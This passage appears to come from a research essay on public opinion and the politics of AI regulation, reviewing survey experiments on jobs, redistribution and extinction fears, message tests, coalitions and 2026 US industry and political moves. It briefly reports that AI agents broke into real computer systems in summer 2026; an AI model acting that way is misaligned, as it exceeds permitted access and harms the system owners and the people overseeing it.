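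Participants could then choose any of nine specific policies, and the content of the statement affected these choices much less. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, for constraints on large technology companies and for education, by similar amounts. The optimistic statement about new jobs increased support for redistribution about as much as the pessimistic one about lost jobs. Reading about AI may simply have made people more willing to select policies that involve government action. The clearest exception was a tax on firms that use robots, which people supported significantly more after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

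The effects may also have faded. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. If the four groups were similar in size, each had about 750 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of 6.7 points. But the groups' answers were so close that there was little sign of a lasting effect. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had fallen, so participants had heard a lot of other political news.

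#### From wanting a policy to signing a petition

Battiston and colleagues also measured a small political action. Participants could say that they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements. At the end of the survey, they received a link to the petition they had chosen.

About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Some of this gap came from the study's design. The researchers wanted to offer the link as soon as people chose a petition, but the polling company did not allow it, so participants had time to lose interest. Signing also meant leaving the survey for another website. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about any study that measures only stated support.

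The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered the share of people who said they would sign by about three points. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses, made people more likely to want action from politicians but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The abstract's conclusion that politicising AI reduces engagement is therefore broader than the results support.

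The effect on real signatures is unknown, because Battiston and colleagues could not link signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. They calculate that the same rate in the whole population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. This seems optimistic, since people who accept paid surveys and have just read about AI differ from the general public, and no campaign could put a petition in front of every adult.

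Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Reading any statement tended to move people away from the view they already held. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the other two raised concern about jobs mostly among people who were initially optimistic. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this moderation helps explain why parties have not built campaigns around AI.

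However, the statements increased polarisation among some groups, including people over 65, people whose occupations are highly exposed to AI, and those not in work, education or training. Exposed workers may therefore divide over AI even if the public as a whole does not. An earlier experiment by Borwein and colleagues (2024), which Battiston and colleagues cite, found that automation and AI raised support for candidates who promised to protect workers less than offshoring (moving jobs abroad) did. One possible reason is that voters can blame offshoring on foreign competitors or a trade agreement, while many of them use AI themselves, but the experiment did not establish this.

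### Watching AI do one's work, and working with it

Statements about the national economy don't tell people how AI will affect their own jobs, so Anelli and colleagues (2025) tried to make the threat personal. As Battiston and colleagues describe the experiment, workers watched videos of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, performing the task most central to their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as regulating AI and taxing automation, but had no effect on support for ordinary redistribution.

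The risk-insurance framework predicts otherwise, because people who fear for their jobs should also want better unemployment benefits. But a worker who has just watched a machine do their job may care more about keeping the job than about unemployment payments. Those payments replace only part of a wage, and a job also gives people status and a use for their skills. Gallego and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in an experiment before the spread of generative AI. Information about technological risk increased support for slowing technological change but left support for compensation unchanged.

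In a series of studies by Zhang (2022), participants learned about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. This changed their factual beliefs about the risk but not their preferences on either kind of policy. One possible reason, mentioned by Haslberger and colleagues, is that people often fail to act on information even when real contact with a technology would change their behaviour.

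Haslberger and colleagues therefore had people use the technology itself. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and asked the other 537 not to use it. Everyone did the same three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage.

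In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and more likely to call it beneficial both to themselves and to society. They also supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. They did not think they were more likely to lose their job to technology or to someone better at using it. Before collecting the data, the researchers had correctly predicted the increase in support for progressive social policy, but they had also expected people to become more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

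The abstract of the later journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), describes a narrower effect, an increase in support for activating policies such as retraining. The finding on social policy is therefore stronger for help in finding and keeping work than for benefits in general.

Using ChatGPT for half an hour made participants more generous towards people who might lose from AI. It also made them less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to support government limits on its use. This second result matters more for efforts to limit AI.

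The sample limits how far this result applies. Most British people had not yet used generative AI in July 2023, so participants may have thought of themselves as early adopters who would be ahead of other workers. With groups of about 500, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about nine percentage points in answers to a yes-or-no question, so this one may have missed a smaller increase in fear. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also much weaker than current systems. It could help workers with tasks such as improving an email, but it was not obvious that it could replace them.

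The studies by Anelli and colleagues and by Haslberger and colleagues thus produced nearly opposite results.

| Study | What participants experienced | Support for restricting AI | Support for social policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues | Information about technological risk | Increased (slowing technological change) | No increase in support for compensation |
| Anelli and colleagues | Videos of AI doing their main task | Increased | No effect on redistribution |
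| Haslberger and colleagues | Doing tasks with ChatGPT | Decreased | Increased, mainly for activating policies |
| Battiston and colleagues | A pessimistic statement about jobs | Slight increase, similar after other statements | Slight increase, similar after other statements |

The two studies differ in how participants encountered the technology. People who watched AI complete their main task saw a substitute for themselves, while people who used it saw a tool that they controlled. If that explains the results, opinion will depend on how employers introduce AI. Workers may come to support the technology if their company gives them a useful assistant, but favor restrictions if it makes them watch AI do their jobs. The studies also involved different people, countries and years, so this explanation remains a guess.

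### Self-interest and concern for society

People may want rules on AI because they fear for their own jobs or because they worry about how AI will affect everyone else. Political scientists call the second motive sociotropic. The difference matters for collective action because compensating people who lose their jobs might satisfy those who think only of themselves, but it would reassure those who worry about the whole country only if they could see it reaching others.

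The experiment by Anelli and colleagues gives the best evidence for self-interest, since the videos showed each worker's own main task. Battiston and colleagues' results point towards concern for society, because their pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. If anything, all the statements made participants slightly more optimistic about their own prospects.

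Haslberger and colleagues also favour the sociotropic explanation. On their account, people who used ChatGPT expected to benefit personally, but realised that less adaptable workers might suffer through no fault of their own and wanted the government to help them. These users may also have concluded that productivity gains from AI would be large enough to pay for that help. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers developed it after their first hypotheses had failed, so testing it would require a new experiment.

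Concern for society can also be self-interested. Rueda and Stegmueller (2016), cited by Haslberger and colleagues, found that fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of redistribution than rich people elsewhere. A well-paid programmer who expects to keep her job may support retraining because she doesn't want to live among large numbers of unemployed people. Similarly, anyone who helps protect society from a catastrophic loss of control over AI also protects themselves.

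*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that tried to compare the two motives. Participants read about technology's effects either on routine work or on white-collar work. If self-interest matters, those who read about their own kind of work should want more regulation than those who read about someone else's. If concern for society matters, reading about either should increase support. On average, participants responded only modestly to the information, so the experiment provides little evidence about their motives.

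Neither motive seems to depend much on how unequal people expect AI to make their country. In 34 of the 37 countries in the Pew survey, people were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Even in the countries where people most often expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, such as South Korea, Australia and the United States, only about four in ten adults or somewhat more expected this. In many countries, a large minority expected little change or had no opinion.

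People therefore connect AI with lost jobs more readily than with concentrated wealth. That would help explain why news of extra profit did not make people want stricter rules in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey. It also means that people with no settled opinion on who will gain could still move in either direction as profits grow or politicians begin to talk about them.

Some research still under way may separate the two motives better. *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, a conference paper by Grant, Green and Evans, compares the effect of exposure to AI at work with that of worries about the national economy and about democracy in Britain and the United States. Including democracy is useful because a person may expect no economic harm from AI and still fear that its owners will become too powerful.

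### From rules at work to limits on frontier AI

None of these experiments varied the distribution of AI's gains and then measured support for limits on frontier AI or for an international agreement. Newer studies also focus on employment. An Italian trial, *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, tells participants that AI replaces workers, helps them, or requires new skills. It measures support for unemployment benefits, job-retention schemes, minimum incomes, training and hiring subsidies. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, presented at a conference in April 2026, surveys 6,000 people in exposed occupations in the United States, Germany and Italy about policies to address AI's effects at work.

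Support for workplace rules should not be treated as support for limits on frontier AI, because a government could adopt either without the other. A rule requiring employers to consult staff before replacing them would protect some jobs but would not stop AI companies from training more powerful models. A limit on training might prevent a catastrophe but would not save the job of a call-centre worker whose employer already had a model good enough to do the work. Fear of unemployment could therefore lead to strict rules on layoffs and no limits on the most dangerous systems.

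Haslberger and colleagues came closest to measuring the relevant attitudes, since they asked about threats to humanity and limits on AI. They found that a good experience with the technology made people less worried and less supportive of limits. Sacchi and Buzzelli's finding on new jobs is consistent with this. Both results lend some support to the idea that sharing AI's gains would weaken demand for restraint, as the earlier calculations suggested for people who think the danger is small. But nobody told these participants that AI had a particular chance of killing them. People who accept an AI system that creates jobs might refuse the same system if they believed it also carried a 10% chance of catastrophe.

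A direct test would separately vary who gains from AI and how likely catastrophe is. Participants would learn either that AI's gains would go to a few owners or that everyone would receive a share, and either that experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or at 15%. They would then decide whether to support a treaty that limited frontier AI and delayed the gains by several years. Under the calculations with logarithmic utility, equal sharing should reduce support for the treaty at 1%. At 15%, people should support the treaty whether or not they shared in the gains, apart from the few who expected to become very rich. Concentrating the gains would instead raise support at both levels of risk if participants resented the inequality itself, or lower it at both if the inequality made them distrust any collective effort.

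Such an experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in support between two groups, which is about the size of the changes in willingness to sign a petition. With four groups, that is more than 17,000 people. Detecting a seven-point difference, about the effect of the pessimistic statement on demand for intervention, would take only about 800 people per group.

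Real action is harder to study because few people take it. If 3% of people sign a petition when the gains are shared and 4% when they are concentrated, detecting the difference would take about 5,300 people per group, roughly twice as many as read each statement in Battiston and colleagues' study. Researchers could reduce this number by offering participants an action that more of them will take, such as giving part of their survey payment to a group that campaigns for a treaty.

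Participants would also have to believe the promise of a share. People who have seen earlier gains go to others may dismiss a promise made in a questionnaire, and their answers would then reflect their distrust of it, not their view of the share itself. Researchers could test for this by asking participants how likely they think they would be to receive the money, or by comparing a vague promise with one that names a fund, a payment and a date. People might still respond differently to a real payment than to any promise, and researchers cannot pay out the gains from a technology that does not yet exist.

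## Whether fear for jobs helps or displaces concern about catastrophe

Far more people fear that AI will take jobs than fear that it will kill everyone. Campaigners who want limits on frontier AI could therefore gain many supporters by talking about jobs, but those supporters might settle for rules on layoffs instead. Fear for jobs might even displace concern about catastrophe, because voters and legislators have limited time for AI.

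### The argument for starting with jobs

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to move the public, for psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to information that touches their own lives. Losing a job is familiar, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

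Their evidence on opinion comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to engage the public on AI risks. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. People on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's harms than respondents in general. The income gap was less clear in the Quinnipiac poll of Americans, where concern hardly changed below a household income of $200,000.

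Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that better-off people see AI as one more part of a system that works for them, while poorer people see it as part of a system that doesn't. If so, poorer people's dislike of AI comes partly from a wider grievance, and rules on AI alone would not remove it.

However, the people they recommend recruiting are not poor. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions and chose two that were unusually concerned about AI and unusually likely to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are highly educated, mostly hold mid-level office jobs, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost all their work. "World Guardians" are more affluent and a little older, and worry more about society than about their own jobs. A movement built on these groups would mainly represent people who already have some influence, even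 if poorer people are more worried.

### What the message test measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least.

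Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, and people also tended to reject those about inequality. The low score for inequality fits the earlier finding that people connect AI with lost jobs more readily than with concentrated wealth, although people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they want governments to regulate AI. This gives them no obvious reason to favour jobs over extinction, since they take the danger of extinction seriously. They do have an interest in showing that the public can be mobilised, but their method cannot show that. It ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come first even if none of the messages would persuade anyone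 to act. If jobs messages led 3% of readers to sign a petition and extinction messages led 1%, the ranking could look the same as if the figures were 30% and 10%.

The ranking may also fail to show which message would recruit the most people to a campaign. Suppose that, out of 100 readers, an extinction message puts off 60 but persuades five to join, while a jobs message mildly appeals to nearly everyone but persuades only two. The jobs message would rank higher but recruit fewer members. Nobody in the study had to sign or join anything, and Battiston and colleagues found that only about one in 14 people who said they would sign a petition did so.

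With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can drag down the average, as happened with mental health. The abstract's claim that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is too strong, because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for the jobs strategy, since people who blame themselves for falling behind have little reason to lobby anyone.

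The style of a message could also matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 participants, in which stories about one identifiable victim raised concern about AI significantly more than statistics did. Such stories are easier to tell about jobs and children than about extinction. In the Seismic test, though, theme mattered more than style, and plain statements of risk did better than vivid storytelling on jobs and children.

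A better test would show each person one message and count who acts. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes such an experiment planned by Social Change Lab, a British research group, with outcomes including signing a petition and joining a campaign. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports other research by the group, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. So a grave danger may move people if they can picture it.

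### Whether one fear crowds out the other

Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that these warnings distract from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract from present harms.

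Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines about AI affect individuals' views of its harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Participants read either no headlines or five about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

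The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently change people's views of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. This drop was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

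The third experiment did not find an effect, and its reported probabilities imply that the existential headlines could plausibly have lowered ratings of immediate harms by at most about 0.2 points out of ten. But participants read only a few headlines and answered straight afterwards, so a long campaign could work differently.

*Jobs first, catastrophe second*

Campaigners who lead with jobs need to know whether attention to immediate harms lowers concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi collected data for a partial test, because the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. Their article plots each group's ratings, but its text gives estimates only for the effects of the existential headlines. The data are public, so other researchers could estimate the effect of reading about immediate harms. With about 1,200 people per group, the third experiment could reliably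 detect a fall of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

That calculation would still not isolate the effect of fear for jobs, because the headlines covered several immediate harms. It would also measure only what people believe. Someone could read about job losses, remain just as worried about catastrophe, and still spend their limited campaigning time on redundancy pay. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policy, but the article's main results do not include those answers.

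*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments as evidence that, in general, concern about one AI danger seldom reduces concern about another. This may be true of what people feel, but legislatures have limited committee time and charities have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to official agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

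### Opinion after the summer of 2026

All of this research predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems, and that September, when company leaders called for a slower pace. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in late June, up from 37% in 2021 but the same as in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that concern was rising quickly by late September.

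More Americans still see a high risk to jobs from AI's growth than a high risk of extinction. The table gives the share who saw a high risk of each danger in an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Danger | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
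| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

People rated hacking by AI as a greater danger than unemployment or extinction. Hacking by AI had recently been in the news, and it may give people the concrete example that loss of control lacked in 2025. But people can fear hacking because of their bank accounts without ever thinking about losing control of AI, and the poll measured perceived risk, not willingness to act. None of the polls described here repeated the message test, so its original ranking may be out of date.

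Fewer people saw a high risk of extinction (33%) than a high risk to jobs, but extinction is no longer a fringe concern. Views on extinction also differed more by party. Forty percent of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while majorities in both parties and at every income level saw a high risk to jobs.

These percentages don't show whether the same people hold both fears. With 65% worried about jobs and 33% about extinction, the overlap could be anything from nobody to everyone who fears extinction. In the Associated Press poll described earlier, though, about 80% wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and about 80% wanted it to prioritise human control of AI, so at least about 60% must have wanted both.

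One of the people interviewed for that poll had both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. A campaign would only need to convince him that acting would make a difference.

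### Which policies address which danger

People who hold both fears can still want different laws. The table sorts some common proposals by the danger they would reduce.

| Policy | Job losses | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots or on AI that replaces workers | Makes replacing workers more expensive | Little effect |
| Notice before dismissals | Gives workers time to find other work | None |
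| Safety tests before a frontier model's release | None | Could stop a dangerous model |
| Limit on the pace of development | Delays models that could replace more workers | Gives time for safety research |
| Limit on computing power for training | Delays models that could replace more workers | Could stop the most dangerous training |
| Limit on total computing power | Also restricts use of existing models | Could stop the most dangerous training |

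The entries assume that the rules cover all the leading companies. Companies need chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, so a limit on total computing power would protect more jobs than a limit on training. It would also take useful services away from more people, so it would probably meet more opposition.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure to address everyday harms to extend to catastrophic ones. Their main example is the suicides of young people who had used chatbots. These deaths could lead governments to require testing before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. A regulator that can test a chatbot's effects on children could later test for more dangerous abilities. They also warn that governments might settle for shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

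This argument works much better for harm to children than for job loss. A safety test can find the fault in a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but an AI system that replaces an accountant is doing what its maker intended and could pass every safety test. Fear for jobs therefore leads more naturally to taxes, dismissal rules and retraining, none of which gives anyone the power to inspect a frontier model.

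Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, dispute this separation. They cite the argument that people influence society partly because it needs their work, so replacing workers could weaken human control even if no AI system rebels. On that view, a policy that keeps people in work also protects against a slow form of catastrophe. But their recommendations include support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work trains AI, and neither would stop a company from building a model it cannot control.

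### When the two concerns make one coalition

Suppose that of 100 voters, 35 care most about jobs, 20 care most about catastrophe, and 45 oppose any new rule. If people support only the policies that address their main concern, a robot tax gets 35 votes and mandatory safety tests get 20. A limit on the pace of development addresses both concerns, so it gets 55 votes and passes, even if the two groups disagree about why AI is dangerous.

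A protest in London in February 2026 brought such groups together on a small scale. Transformer estimates that 300 people attended at its peak, including campaigners against extinction risk, illustrators who feared for their work and people worried about data centres' water use. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told them they had all reached the same conclusion, that AI development should slow down. In September, Americans also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

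The majority in the example is fragile: if a law on severance pay satisfies just six of the 35 voters who care about jobs, support for the limit falls to 49. Opponents of limits therefore have a reason to offer workers help, which may be worth having in itself. Compensation does less to split the coalition when workers doubt it will last or when many of them also fear catastrophe.

The groups may also disagree about when a limit should end. If researchers showed that a new model was safe, people who feared only catastrophe would have no reason to delay it further, but people who feared for their jobs would have as much reason as before, or more if the model was very capable. A law that lifts the limit once models pass safety tests would therefore alarm the second group unless it also promised something for workers.

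A bargain can also combine separate laws, with each group supporting the other's in return. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) notes that California's 2025 session passed both a law on chatbots and SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The timing doesn't show that concern about chatbots helped SB 53 pass, and the post calls the link between narrow harms and frontier rules unproven. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have required safety tests before release.

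## How parties, companies and wealthy donors turn opinion into policy or block it

People who want AI to slow down need a party to propose a limit, a legislature to pass it and a government to enforce it. The companies the limit would restrain can intervene at each stage, and a few companies can organise much more easily than millions of voters.

### Large stakes and small ones

Suppose a rule on frontier AI would cost each of five companies €2 billion and be worth €100 to each of 300 million people. The companies would lose €10 billion in total, and the public would gain €30 billion. Yet one company could reasonably spend up to €20 million to lower the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. The same change is worth €1 to a citizen, who couldn't bring it about alone. Olson used this kind of reasoning to explain why small groups often defeat much larger ones that have more to gain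 in total.

Companies spend very little on influence compared with what they have at stake. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent $6.04 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and is worth about $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). If a new rule would cut that value by 1%, or $60 billion, then lowering the rule's chance of passing by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $6 million to Nvidia, about what it spent on lobbying.

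Rules whose costs fall on a few organisations and whose benefits spread across everyone do sometimes pass. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that this requires somebody to take up the public's cause, often with the help of a scandal or a crisis. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were such a crisis. A security scandal at Nvidia that November was a smaller example, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it prompted a push in both American parties for tighter controls on chip exports.

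### What parties propose

Parties decide which public worries become proposals. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed what politicians said about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Searches in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A large language model, given no information about the speaker's party, identified 5,317 of these that connected AI with work, or about one in 285 of all the speeches. The model also recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker wanted. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model on whether they concerned AI and work in 97.8% of them. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, a second coder agreed in 85.8%.

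| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

Politicians rarely proposed compensation, although the risk-insurance framework predicts that fear of unemployment will create demand for it. Copyright and the creative industries accounted for 36% of the regulation they proposed, and safeguards against job loss for only 27%. Job safeguards made up roughly 6% of all responses, although more than half of the threats speakers described were about lost jobs and income.

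Parties discussed AI and work about equally often but described it very differently. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers mentioned opportunities in 80–86% of their speeches and threats in about a third. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but favoured enabling policies over restrictive ones, while greens split evenly between the two. Only the radical left mainly proposed regulation.

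Radical-right parties talk about AI much as the mainstream right does. This is surprising because earlier research, including a 2021 study of industrial robots by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competition and the danger of falling behind fit the radical right's existing message better than workplace rules do.

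Exposed workers may still have good reasons for voting as they do, since they may care more about immigration than about AI. Chueri and Törnberg also point out that their evidence cannot prove a gap between voters and parties, because studies of opinion cover different people, countries and years. Any gap may also close, since a party might win over radical-right voters on this issue. In Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, these voters changed their views on AI rules as much as other voters when they learned about the effects on jobs.

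Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were friendlier to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. A party that promises limits on AI in opposition may therefore support them less once voters hold it responsible for growth, though the study doesn't establish that taking office causes the change. The study covers only speeches about work, so it doesn't directly measure parties' positions on catastrophic risk, and it ends before the summer of 2026.

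### The American coalitions of 2026

Fights over AI in the United States have not closely followed party lines. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, announced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Sanders had released a report the previous October warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. By limiting total computing power, a moratorium could attract people who fear for their jobs and people who fear catastrophe, along with those who object to noise and electricity bills.

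President Donald Trump strongly supports building data centres, but many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as the election approached, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Some Democrats also oppose a national ban. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said parts of the country want the economic development.

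Unions and populists of both parties have more often joined in opposing attempts to override state AI laws. Congress could override them through preemption, in which a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had opposed the ban. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, has worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill to make developers of advanced AI submit to federal evaluation.

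#### The proposals to slow frontier AI

Other calls for restraint came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies wrote the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to accept outside evaluators whatever its rivals did.

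The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to the broadcaster ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

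Coordination of this kind also needs the government's help, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Infobae reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 on antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, supervision by their boards and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

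Critics objected that the accord left the companies in charge. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued that the Nvidia scandal showed why Congress had to pass laws. All six executives who signed the accord run companies it covers, so the people with the most to gain from AI helped set their own limits.

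### Why people who stand to gain ask for limits

Self-interest alone could lead people who might become enormously rich from AI to want it slowed, if they think the danger is large enough. In the earlier example of a single gamble, someone who was already rich and expected an 11-fold gain would refuse any chance of death above 22%. The Associated Press reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25%. If he meant that everyone would die, he should refuse the gamble, though he may have had less extreme outcomes in mind. Someone with this view might keep building AI because rivals would continue anyway, but would still have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

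Companies can also have commercial reasons to want regulation or voluntary agreements. Rules that require audits and paperwork burden small companies more than large ones, and a freeze on development would keep the leading company ahead. A voluntary agreement may persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a law. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between moral and commercial supporters of a rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans by selling alcohol illegally.

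Comparing how much each proposal would require its proponent to sacrifice can help separate these motives, though not completely. Signing a voluntary accord requires little sacrifice, as does asking all companies to slow down before anyone has drafted the rule. Letting outsiders into one's own company without waiting for competitors requires more, as does funding the election of people who want to regulate one's own industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political network that supports stricter rules. The donation is some evidence of sincerity, but a company that expects to meet strict standards more easily than its rivals might do the same.

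A company's leaders can also take a different position from the company. While Altman was supporting a slower pace, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main funders of Leading the Future, the network that opposes Public First and wants light regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he had given it $25 million and planned to give the same amount again, but withdrew the second donation after many OpenAI employees objected. Employees of a leading AI company often own shares in it, so their protest went against their narrow financial interest.

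#### Redistribution without regulation

Wealthy people in technology don't necessarily share the politics of other rich people. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and other leaders of technology companies and compared their views with those of other Americans, including campaign donors. The technology entrepreneurs supported redistribution, liberal social policies and globalisation but opposed regulation, a combination that was rare among other economic elites. The paper attributes this partly to values that people in the industry share, not only to their financial interests.

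If those views still hold, technology leaders may be more willing to pay people who lose from AI than to accept limits on building it. Proposals from inside the industry for public wealth funds would fit this pattern. Payments in place of limits would do little for people who worry mainly about catastrophe.

The survey predates the current AI boom, and the largest donors now look different. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans. These donors may never have been typical of their industry, or they may care more about avoiding regulation than about redistribution when choosing a party.

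### How much companies spend

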